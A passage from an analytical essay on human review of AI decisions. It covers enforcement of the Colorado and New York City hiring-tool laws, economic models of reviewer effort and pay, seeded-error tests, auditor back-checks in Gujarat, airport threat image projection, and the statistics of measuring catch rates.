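For now, the department can't enforce the act. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in April 2026 over the earlier Colorado law. Staney adds that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Unless the judge rules soon, companies will have duties from 1 January that nobody can enforce.

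Even then, enforcement may start slowly. According to Crenshaw, the department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind the department later, and asked for at least twelve months before the duties apply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined two other consumer groups in urging stronger rules. An undefined promise of leniency leaves companies with nothing to rely on and applicants unable to tell which violations the department will ignore.

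Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters use enough discretion to put the tool outside the law and then publish nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

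The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and three quarters did not reach the right department. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two.

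The auditors suspected violations in the 17 cases, but no court had ruled on them. Still, two public bodies reviewed the same companies under the same law and reached very different results. Complaints were also a poor way to find violations, because a candidate who receives no notice may never know that a tool scored them.

### A duty to review and a duty to catch errors

Stricter enforcement would make nominal review riskier for companies, but it would not ensure that reviewers who genuinely examine cases notice mistakes. Suppose two benefits offices each give trained clerks the full file, 15 minutes and the authority to override the AI. Clerks in one office notice 80% of the AI's errors and clerks in the other notice 20%, yet both offices could satisfy every depth requirement in the earlier table. Colorado requires deployers to keep records for three years to demonstrate compliance, but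 both offices' records can show careful procedure without revealing this difference. Ben Green's critique of oversight policies is about this gap between requiring people to oversee an algorithm and knowing that they can.

Lawmakers have good reasons to regulate the process. An investigator can check from documents whether Lee had 18 seconds or an hour per candidate, but can't easily establish who should have got the job. Many hiring decisions have no single right answer, so a catch rate would mean little. A company that hires twice a year would never have enough cases to estimate one.

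These reasons don't apply to a large office that decides whether applicants' earnings are below a fixed limit. Most of those decisions have a right answer, and the office makes enough of them to measure how often reviewers notice a mistake. Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", which could support a demand for such evidence, but it sets no measure of effectiveness. New York's bias audits measure the results of the tool's selections but not of the recruiters' reviews.

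A law could require process records from every deployer, and require measured catch rates only from deployers that make many decisions with checkable answers. Lee's company would then have to prove that Lee had the time, evidence and authority to disagree with the ranking. The benefits office would also have to show that its clerks notice when the AI misreads a payslip.

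## Why individual motivation is a weak basis

Clerks have to look for misread payslips before they can notice one. The cheapest way to get them to look is to hire conscientious people, tell them how much depends on their work, and trust them to read carefully. The argument against relying on this is that careful review takes effort, and an employer can't easily see how much effort a reviewer makes. As the AI improves, that effort changes the outcome less often, so the reward for it shrinks unless the design of the job supplies one.

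### A cost that falls on the reviewer

Even a small cost can lead a well-informed person to accept advice that is worse than their own judgement. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a self-interested person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. That person accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the effort of working out an answer counts as 1, and the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one comes to 10 in the same units. A person will then give up as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy to avoid the work, so a clerk who would be right 90% of the time accepts an AI that is right 80% of the time. More information about the AI would not help, because the clerk already knows both figures, but easier checking or higher stakes would.

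Checking less is not always a mistake, though. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates an error rate below which checking is not worthwhile even for someone who counts the full cost of every missed error:

threshold = average time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it)

If checking a case takes 5 minutes, and an error takes 10 minutes to repair when caught and 600 to deal with when missed, checking saves time once the error rate exceeds a threshold of 5/590, or about 0.85%. The AI in the invented benefits office gets 2% of cases wrong, so checking is worthwhile. But most of those 600 minutes fall on the applicant and on whoever handles the appeal. A clerk who counts only 60 of them has a threshold of 5/50, or 10%, and won't check.

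The effort of checking therefore matters most when errors hurt somebody other than the reviewer. Better design can reduce that effort. If showing the payslip next to the AI's reading of it cut the time needed to find an error to one minute, the same clerk's threshold would fall to 2%.

### What an employer can see

Employers can detect a complete lack of effort. Cigna's records showed that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. But an employer can't tell from a log whether a clerk who had a file open for 15 minutes read it closely.

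A manager can't learn much about effort from results either. Suppose a clerk approves 24 ordinary files a day without reading them. On about six days in ten, the AI makes no mistakes, so neither does the clerk. On those days, the clerk's results would be identical to a careful colleague's.

### Better AI, less reason to look

In 2025, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described a "human–AI contracting paradox". According to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A company may then rationally delay adopting a better AI, run it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

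An earlier field experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found a similar pattern among 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 résumés. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and did worse than those with a weaker one. This evidence is useful because the participants were professionals, but it doesn't show that a smaller reward caused the drop in effort. The recruiters may instead have trusted the better AI too much.

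Under selective review, a clerk who checks a file is about six times as likely to find an error, because 12.5% of the 96 flagged files contain one, compared with 2% of all applications. Bastani and Cachon likewise favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors.

A clerk's reason to check an AI's decisions also depends on how severe its errors are. If a new AI makes half as many errors but each one does twice the damage, a clerk who cares about the damage has as much reason to check as before.

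### The price of paying for correct results

An obvious response is to pay reviewers for accuracy. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out what that would cost, using these quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the AI's output is wrong.
- **e** is the reviewer's effort, from 0 (accepting everything) to 1 (the greatest possible effort).
- **c(e)** is what that effort costs the reviewer.
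- **q(e)** is the chance that the reviewer corrects the AI's output when it is wrong.

The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so the chance that it is right is 1 − p(1 − q(e)). In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If the employer pays R for each correct output, the reviewer chooses e to maximise

R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

A little extra effort earns the reviewer money at the rate Rp and adds to their burden at the rate e. They stop adding effort when the two rates are equal, so e = Rp. The table shows what it takes to hold effort at 0.5.

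| AI's error rate (p) | Pay per correct output (R) | Average pay per case with no effort | Average pay per case at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49.50 | 49.75 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 499.50 | 499.75 |

In every row of the table, effort earns the reviewer an extra 0.25 per case. To offer that, the employer has to pay more and more for outputs that would have been right anyway. If half effort on one file costs a clerk the equivalent of 50p, one unit is £4. At an error rate of 1%, the employer would then pay about £200 per file to get 50p worth of effort.

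### How general is the result?

Yin and colleagues prove that no linear payment for accuracy avoids the problem when reviewers care only about their average pay. If W is the pay per case and E[W] its average, sustaining a given level of effort requires

E[W] ≥ C / p

where C is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. Paying only for randomly checked cases doesn't help, because the AI got most of those right too. Yin and colleagues treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of this theorem.

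A second theorem covers any payment rule that depends on which outputs are correct, including rules that compare reviewers with each other, as long as more correct outputs never reduce a reviewer's pay:

E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C log(1/p))

μ gives the value a reviewer places on a sum of money, and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. For a reviewer who values every extra pound equally, this minimum only triples as p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while 1/p rises a hundredfold. The minimum still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

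The theorems assume that reviewers know p and the payment rule, and choose the level of effort that is best for themselves. The theorems also assume that each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last and no more productive, and that pay can't be negative.

The proof of the second theorem also requires the same payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate, p, can spend less. At p = 0.01, it could pay 82 units for each batch of 100 files found to contain no errors, and nothing for other batches. In the simple case, reviewers would again choose e = 0.5, and the average cost would be about 0.5 per file instead of 49.75. But the employer would have to find out whether all 100 outputs were correct. And if the AI improved to p = 0.001, effort under the same rule would fall to about 0.07.

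Fining reviewers for missed errors would also avoid the problem. At p = 0.01, a fine of 50 units for each missed error gives the same incentive as a reward of 50 units for each correct output, and the average fine is only 0.25 units per file. But for the clerk, whose unit is worth £4, each missed error would mean a £200 fine, even if an AI-written summary had left out the document that revealed it. Few employers could treat staff this way, and any that did would have trouble hiring.

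### When passable work gets easier

AI can also make careful work harder to motivate by making careless work less tiring. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who chooses between high effort, which always succeeds, and low effort, which succeeds with probability q. An employer who can't observe effort, and can't pay less than nothing, gets high effort only if the pay for success is at least

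(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − q)

Suppose low effort succeeds 90% of the time and costs the worker 2, while high effort always succeeds and costs 3. The employer has to pay 10 for success to motivate high effort. If AI cuts the two costs to 1 and 2.5, the required pay rises to 15, because the gap between the costs has grown from 1 to 1.5.

This result depends on the assumption that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues base that assumption on studies of tasks such as writing and customer support. It may not hold for a review job if the AI helps people check, for example by finding the relevant page of a file.

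Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model a different effect, in which better AI makes a worker who shirks more likely to succeed. In the example, if low effort succeeded 95% of the time once the AI arrived, the required pay would double from 15 to 30. Fahn and colleagues find that employers may respond by giving up on careful work and offering worse-paid jobs with lower standards.

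### A bonus for catching planted errors

Yin and colleagues' solution is to pay for performance on seeded tests, where the AI's output is certain to be wrong. Let ρ be the share of cases that are tests and b the bonus for answering a test correctly. In the simple case, the reviewer now maximises

ρ × b × e − e²/2

and chooses e = ρb. If 5% of cases are tests and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 whether the AI makes an error in one case out of ten or one out of a thousand. The average bonus is ρ × b × q(e), or 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per case. That is exactly the extra 0.25 that motivated the reviewer in the earlier table, without all the pay for outputs that were right anyway.

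The employer can run fewer tests and pay a larger bonus. Testing 1% of cases with a bonus of 50 produces the same effort for the same average bonus, although reviewers who dislike risk would value the rarer payment less. Preparing the tests also costs money, which the 0.25 doesn't include.

Planted errors make reviewers' effort matter more often without exposing real applicants to a worse AI. An earlier model by the economist Susan Athey, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, shows why a company might otherwise choose a worse AI. When human effort is essential but poorly rewarded, the best AI may be one whose results conflict with what reviewers want, because reviewers then make an effort to influence the decision.

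The bonus loses its effect if reviewers can recognise the tests. Their effort depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary file is a test. If clerks put that chance at 4% instead of 5%, a bonus of 10 produces effort of 0.4. If they can spot every test before reading it, they will check only the tests. The office could then record a catch rate of 100% on tests while clerks caught none of the AI's real errors.

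Clerks could also exploit the bonus without recognising any tests. If the only possible answers are "award" and "refuse", a clerk who reverses every AI decision gets every test right. That clerk would earn 0.5 per case without reading anything, twice what a clerk earns at half effort. Yin and colleagues' model excludes this strategy because its reviewers never replace a correct output with a wrong one. An office would therefore also have to penalise wrong overrides, for example by including cases where it knows that the AI is right.

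In computer simulations based on survey data, Yin and colleagues' full method, which also chooses which cases to send to people, cost about 80% less than the alternatives for the same statistical precision. But the simulated reviewers followed the model's equations, so this figure is an estimate of the saving if real people did too.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested a different bonus with real people, rewarding them for working without the AI. They recruited 180 people online and showed them up to 30 distorted photographs in five minutes. For each photograph, an AI suggested one of 16 categories and gave its confidence level. Participants could accept the suggestion or classify the photograph themselves. A third of the photographs were easier for people than for the AI, a third were easier for the AI, and the rest were about equally hard for both.

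Sixty people received standard pay of 6p for each correct answer. The others received 3p for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen to classify the image themselves. One group could earn a flat bonus of 3p on every image, and the other a targeted bonus of 6p only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn was £1.80 under all three schemes.

| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
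|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggestions accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI suggestions accepted where the AI was better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people much less willing to accept the AI's suggestions, including good ones. But accuracy rose on the images where the AI was better, so people must have used some of the good advice they declined. Some chose to classify an image themselves, then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. One participant admitted doing the task "in order to receive the bonus" even when the AI was right.

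Participants chose to work alone and then gave the same answer as the AI much more often with the flat bonus (45%) than with standard pay (17%). Not all of these matches were copying, because a careful person will often agree with the AI. But an employer who counted only how often reviewers chose to work alone would have judged the flat bonus very successful.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain than the effect on behaviour. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant differences in overall accuracy, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which chance could easily produce with 60 people in each group. The targeted bonus also increased mental strain, and people who could earn it finished about 24 images, compared with 25 on standard pay and 27 with the flat bonus.

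Other evidence on paying for accuracy is mixed. Lijo cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes. But in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking research, a bonus for accuracy did not raise raters' overall accuracy. Practice may have helped more, since unassisted raters improved from 75.1% in the first wave of experiments to 82.7% in the third. Some of their earlier mistakes therefore probably came from inexperience rather than lack of effort.

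### When reviewers misjudge the AI

Reviewers choose their effort according to how good they think the AI is, which they may misjudge. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who has a fixed number of hours and tries to complete as many successful projects as possible. The worker sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it, and then spends some time checking and correcting the result.

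This example uses their equations. Each project takes an hour to set up, and an hour of checking corrects 63% of the AI's failures. The AI succeeds on its own 29% of the time, but an overconfident worker thinks it succeeds 50% of the time.

| In 100 hours of work | Projects finished | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47 | 32 |
| AI, judged correctly | 62 | 38 |
| AI, overestimated | 100 | 29 |

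The overconfident worker stops checking altogether. They finish more than twice as many projects as they would without AI, but fewer of them succeed. Underestimating the AI is less dangerous in the model. Workers then check too much and benefit less from a better AI, but improvements in the AI never make the total worse.

Lijo tested overconfidence in an experiment in which one AI checked nine figures in briefs written by another. When the checker was told that the writer made a tenth as many errors as it did, it examined seven fewer figures per brief on average. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. The checker was an AI following explicit costs, so the result confirms the logic of the model but doesn't show how people would behave.

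Reviewers who mean well can still review carelessly if they misjudge how reliable the AI is. A clerk who wants to help as many applicants as possible, and wrongly believes that the AI rarely makes mistakes, has an honest reason to read each file less carefully and get through more of them.

### Reviewers who care about their work

Most of these models leave out that people care about doing their job well, which many reviewers would consider obvious. A caseworker who has seen a family evicted may not need a bonus to read the next housing file closely. Sterz and colleagues include fitting intentions among their four conditions for effective oversight, which means a reviewer has to be motivated to do the job properly.

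In Fahn and colleagues' model, intrinsic motivation can explain why workers make some minimum effort, but employers have to pay for anything beyond that. That may be too pessimistic. How careful reviewers remain as the AI improves depends on what they care about.

Suppose a clerk gets no bonus but values each error they correct at m units. In the simple case, they choose effort e = mp, where p is the AI's error rate. If m is 25, effort is 0.5 when the AI gets 2% of cases wrong, but only 0.025 when it gets 0.1% wrong. The motivation that comes from caring about results therefore weakens as errors become rare, just as the incentive from pay does.

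Suppose the clerk takes pride in reading every file properly, whether or not it contains an error. If each unit of effort is worth *a* units of pride to them, they choose *e* = *a*, which does not depend on *p*. An office of such clerks would avoid the paradox as long as their pride lasted.

Whether individual motivation lasts is an empirical question. The Wharton summary states that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but gives no measurements. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues in which working with AI often improved performance but could weaken intrinsic motivation. The tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations found the work repetitive and kept asking whether it made a difference. Reviewers probably find it harder to keep taking pride in careful reading if nobody notices it.

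Caring also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice an error. The mammogram readers who followed wrong suggestions had no obvious reason to want a wrong diagnosis. A motivated clerk with a misleading summary, or only three minutes per file, may still miss the mistake.

### Ethics workers without authority

Some of the best evidence on committed people in unsupportive organisations comes from technology companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. These employees tried to get product teams to find and fix potential harms before launch, usually without the authority to require anything. They did not review individual decisions.

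Ali and colleagues call ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for their work through persuasion and personal relationships. Their coworkers were mostly friendly, but launch deadlines came first. Companies judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and the benefits of preventing harm were hard to express in numbers. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

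Raising a problem could put a person's career at risk. A worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started his company's AI ethics programme. He left because he expected to have to be the whistle-blower, with "no protections in place", if a problem surfaced around a launch. Interviewees said that people from marginalised groups often faced more of this pressure, and that some of them also felt the strongest duty to speak up. A company that relies on individual commitment may therefore burden its least protected employees most.

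Some committed ethics workers got changes made by presenting a harm as a product flaw, or by joining a project early enough to influence its direction. But the result depended on who was on the product team, and some ethics workers stopped dealing with indifferent teams.

The study can't show how common these problems are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so those who agreed may not be typical. Still, the interviews show that motivated people failed to get changes made for reasons that more motivation would not have fixed. A benefits clerk has a narrower job but could face a similar problem if, for example, managers count finished files and treat every override as a delay.

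### Making review worth doing

If working conditions can reduce motivation, they may also be able to increase it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with 12 people from computer science and psychology. Participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective.

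The reviewers preferred approaches that called for judgement, such as working out where the AI was weak or making sure borderline answers got a fair mark. They wanted to know clearly what they were responsible for, understand how the AI reached its marks, contribute meaningfully to the process and have contact with other reviewers. The researchers linked these wishes to the SMART theory of work design, in which good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

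The benefits office could apply some of this cheaply. Clerks could spend part of the week looking for patterns in the AI's mistakes instead of reading one file after another. They could discuss difficult cases with colleagues, and managers could tell them when an override had led to a repair. In the simple model, these changes might raise a, the value a clerk places on careful reading, which doesn't shrink as the AI improves.

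Making review more enjoyable doesn't necessarily make it better. Some workshop participants preferred answers that were easy and pleasant to mark, which may not be the ones the AI gets wrong. The workshops also recorded what people wanted from the job, not how many errors they caught. Motivation is still useful, despite what the incentive models might suggest, because a clerk who doesn't care can waste even the best evidence and the most generous schedule. But an office that redesigns the job to make clerks care more must also check whether they catch more errors.

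## Checks on the reviewers

A manager can't know in advance which clerks will skim files on a busy afternoon or give in to a supervisor who wants the queue cleared. It is safer to assume that any reviewer will sometimes be careless, biased or under pressure, so the office needs ways to find out when this happens. Conscientious clerks lose little from these checks, which also give them evidence if somebody accuses them of rubber-stamping.

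### Six forms of distrust

Laux uses this assumption to set six principles for the people who oversee AI, condensed from the democratic principles of the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Sztompka argued that people can reasonably trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust of officials. Elections remove bad leaders, courts overrule ministers, and a jury has twelve members partly because one of them might be corrupt. The last column of the table shows what each of Laux's principles could mean in the invented benefits office.

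| Principle | What it requires | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons for using the AI, and evidence that its overseers can do their job | The office publishes a trial of its clerks' catch rate before the AI goes live |
| Periodical mandates | Limited terms for outside auditors | An audit firm serves three years, then another takes over |
| Collective decisions | More than one person decides | Three clerks vote on any refusal that could lead to an eviction |
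| Limited competence | Limits on each body's powers, with other bodies to check it | The managers who choose the routing rule do not grade the reviews |
| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals, access to courts and possibly liability | Applicants can appeal to somebody outside the team, and then to a court |
| Transparency | Disclosure of how review works and how well | The office publishes its catch rate and minutes per file every year |

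The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after three years takes away knowledge of the system that the next one has to rebuild. Groups don't always decide better than individuals. The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but Laux points out that two are usually too few for individual mistakes to cancel out, and that larger groups can amplify their members' errors. Laux expects the principles to do more against bad incentives than against lack of skill. Laux argues from democratic theory and does not test whether an office that follows the principles catches more errors.

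### Proof before adoption

The demand for evidence under "justification" draws on *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), which surveys 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require. For example, police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

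Green's second criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can't improve sentencing if it never changes a sentence. Oversight also shifts blame onto lower-level staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

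Green would make an agency justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show in a written report that the use should not be banned outright, that the decision suits an algorithm, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If staff are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can, first from cheap laboratory tests on lay people and then from tests on practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

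The same trial can also test clerks working without the AI, which would answer an agency's fair objection that nobody demanded such proof from them before the AI arrived. The benefits office could give clerks 200 old files with known answers, half with the AI's recommendation and half without, and compare how well they decide. The trial's main weakness is that it lasts days while habits change over years, as they did among Kentucky's judges. Green therefore also asks agencies to keep monitoring oversight after adoption.

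### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on checking reviewers comes from factory audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so a lenient auditor could expect more business.

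The rules already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed their licences to be revoked for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

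The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings would be checked.
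- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old arrangement, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
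| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, a convenient range for an auditor inventing a reading that would pass. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

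Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors in the reformed group can't explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others. The drop was mainly in water pollution and among the worst polluters, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

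Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and audit firms that had recently faced a back-check became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. These findings suggest that accuracy pay and back-checks mattered, but neither finding comes from randomisation. The researchers also expect the changes to depend on one another, because back-checks alone would give weak incentives if a plant could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

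### What carries over to AI review

The 80% fall in false reports is a poor guide to what back-checks would achieve in an ordinary office. A benefits clerk doesn't work for the applicant or the AI's developer, and earns the same salary whether they approve the AI's decision or override it. Many of the clerk's misses will also be honest mistakes, whereas auditors in Gujarat often reported figures they had apparently never measured. Back-checks can make people do work they have been skipping, but do little about errors that a careful clerk still misses.

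The comparison is closer where somebody gains from a favourable review. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor is much like a Gujarati factory, and Laux warns that such auditors may go easy on clients to win repeat work. Staff at naviHealth were reportedly also under pressure to agree with the software. In both cases, an outside body could assign the reviewers and pay them from a common fund.

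Other features of the experiment apply more widely. The new fee covered the cost of the work. A clerk who gets three minutes for a 15-minute file has the same problem as an auditor who gets 24,000 rupees for a 40,000-rupee job. The colleges that did the back-checks never competed with the auditors for work at these plants. The plants had reason to respond to accurate reports, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the study. Similarly, a benefits office that learns how often its AI misreads payslips needs someone with the power to get it fixed.

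### Planted errors at the airport

Airports have used seeded tests to check their security officers. Software projects the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport planted a fake threat in 2.9% of bag images.

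Officers who scored higher on the planted images also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. Officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted threats. Seeded tests can therefore help to identify weaker reviewers, but they can also overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

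One likely reason is that some planted images are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had officers rate a sample of images, and 34% showed a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario. Scores at the airport in the larger study also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues can't tell whether officers got better at finding threats or learned to recognise the images.

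The benefits office could make its tests more realistic by using real mistakes found on appeal, with the names and dates changed. It would have to withdraw each planted file before a letter went out. It should also plant files that the AI got right, because the airport's data contain no usable measure of false alarms. Even good tests cover only the kinds of error the office already knows about.

The airport study measured performance but did not compare officers who faced planted images with officers who didn't, so it can't show that the tests made anyone more vigilant. Buser and colleagues also advise airports to keep their covert tests. The software tells officers at once whether a suspected threat was planted, and some may wrongly assume that a bag with no planted threat is safe.

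### What 12 catches out of 20 can prove

Suppose the office plants 20 errors in a month and its clerks catch 12. The estimated catch rate is 12/20, or 60%, but luck has a large influence on so few tests. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this problem, gives the range of catch rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the interval is centered at 0.584 with a margin of 0.197, so it runs from about 39% to 78%.

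| Errors planted | Errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

If 12 real errors reach the clerks each day, the first row means they could be missing about three to seven. The interval accounts only for chance, so the true catch rate could be below it if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

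Judging individual clerks takes many more tests. Psychologists use "reliability" for the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, with the rest due to chance. At the airport, about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7 in the earlier years. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when the number of tests is multiplied by k:

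new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 20 tests per clerk instead of 100, the reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.32. If clerks differed from each other as much as the airport's officers did, about two thirds of the variation in their scores would be due to chance, so chance would largely determine who was sent for retraining. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for individuals. Reaching that level took an average of 214 tests per officer.

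A clerk who reads 24 files a day reads about 2,900 in half a year, so 100 tests would make up 3.5% of them, close to the airport's share. The office could manage that, but 20 tests spread across the whole team would take much less work and be enough to show that the team misses most errors.

### Re-reading approvals as well as overrides

Re-reading real files can uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The sample has to include approvals, so that clerks can't avoid scrutiny by approving everything. In Gujarat, readings were chosen for back-checks at random, so an auditor could not avoid one by reporting that an industrial plant was clean.

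The office's four reviewers together read 96 flagged files a day, at 15 minutes each. Copying Gujarat's 20% would mean re-reading about 19 of those files, which would take almost five hours a day. Re-reading 5% would take 72 minutes.

If the clerks miss 40% of the 12 errors that reach them each day, a 5% sample would contain about five missed errors a month. A second reader with the same catch rate would find only three of those five, so the office would overestimate how well its clerks catch errors. The engineering colleges avoided much of this problem by measuring the pollution again instead of just reading the auditor's report. The office could similarly phone an employer to confirm the applicant's earnings, which takes longer but gives a better answer than a second opinion on the same papers.

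No experiment has isolated the effect of random re-review. But it was part of the Gujarat package, so it is better supported than most proposals for checking AI reviewers, although the evidence comes from a different kind of work.

### A second reviewer for every case

If two clerks each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4). If either clerk can override the AI alone, the pair catches 84%, but wrong overrides nearly double. If both must agree to an override, the catch rate falls to 36%.

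With the same staff, adding a second reading would also cut the time for each reading from 15 minutes per file to seven and a half. If one 15-minute reading catches 60% of errors, each shorter reading would need to catch at least 37% for the two together to match it, again assuming their misses are unrelated. Clerks who rely on the same faulty AI summary will tend to miss the same errors.

Many hospitals have long used this check, requiring two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before giving it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Double-checking reduced errors by 29%, but preventing one error took about 1,160 double-checks, and the researchers questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

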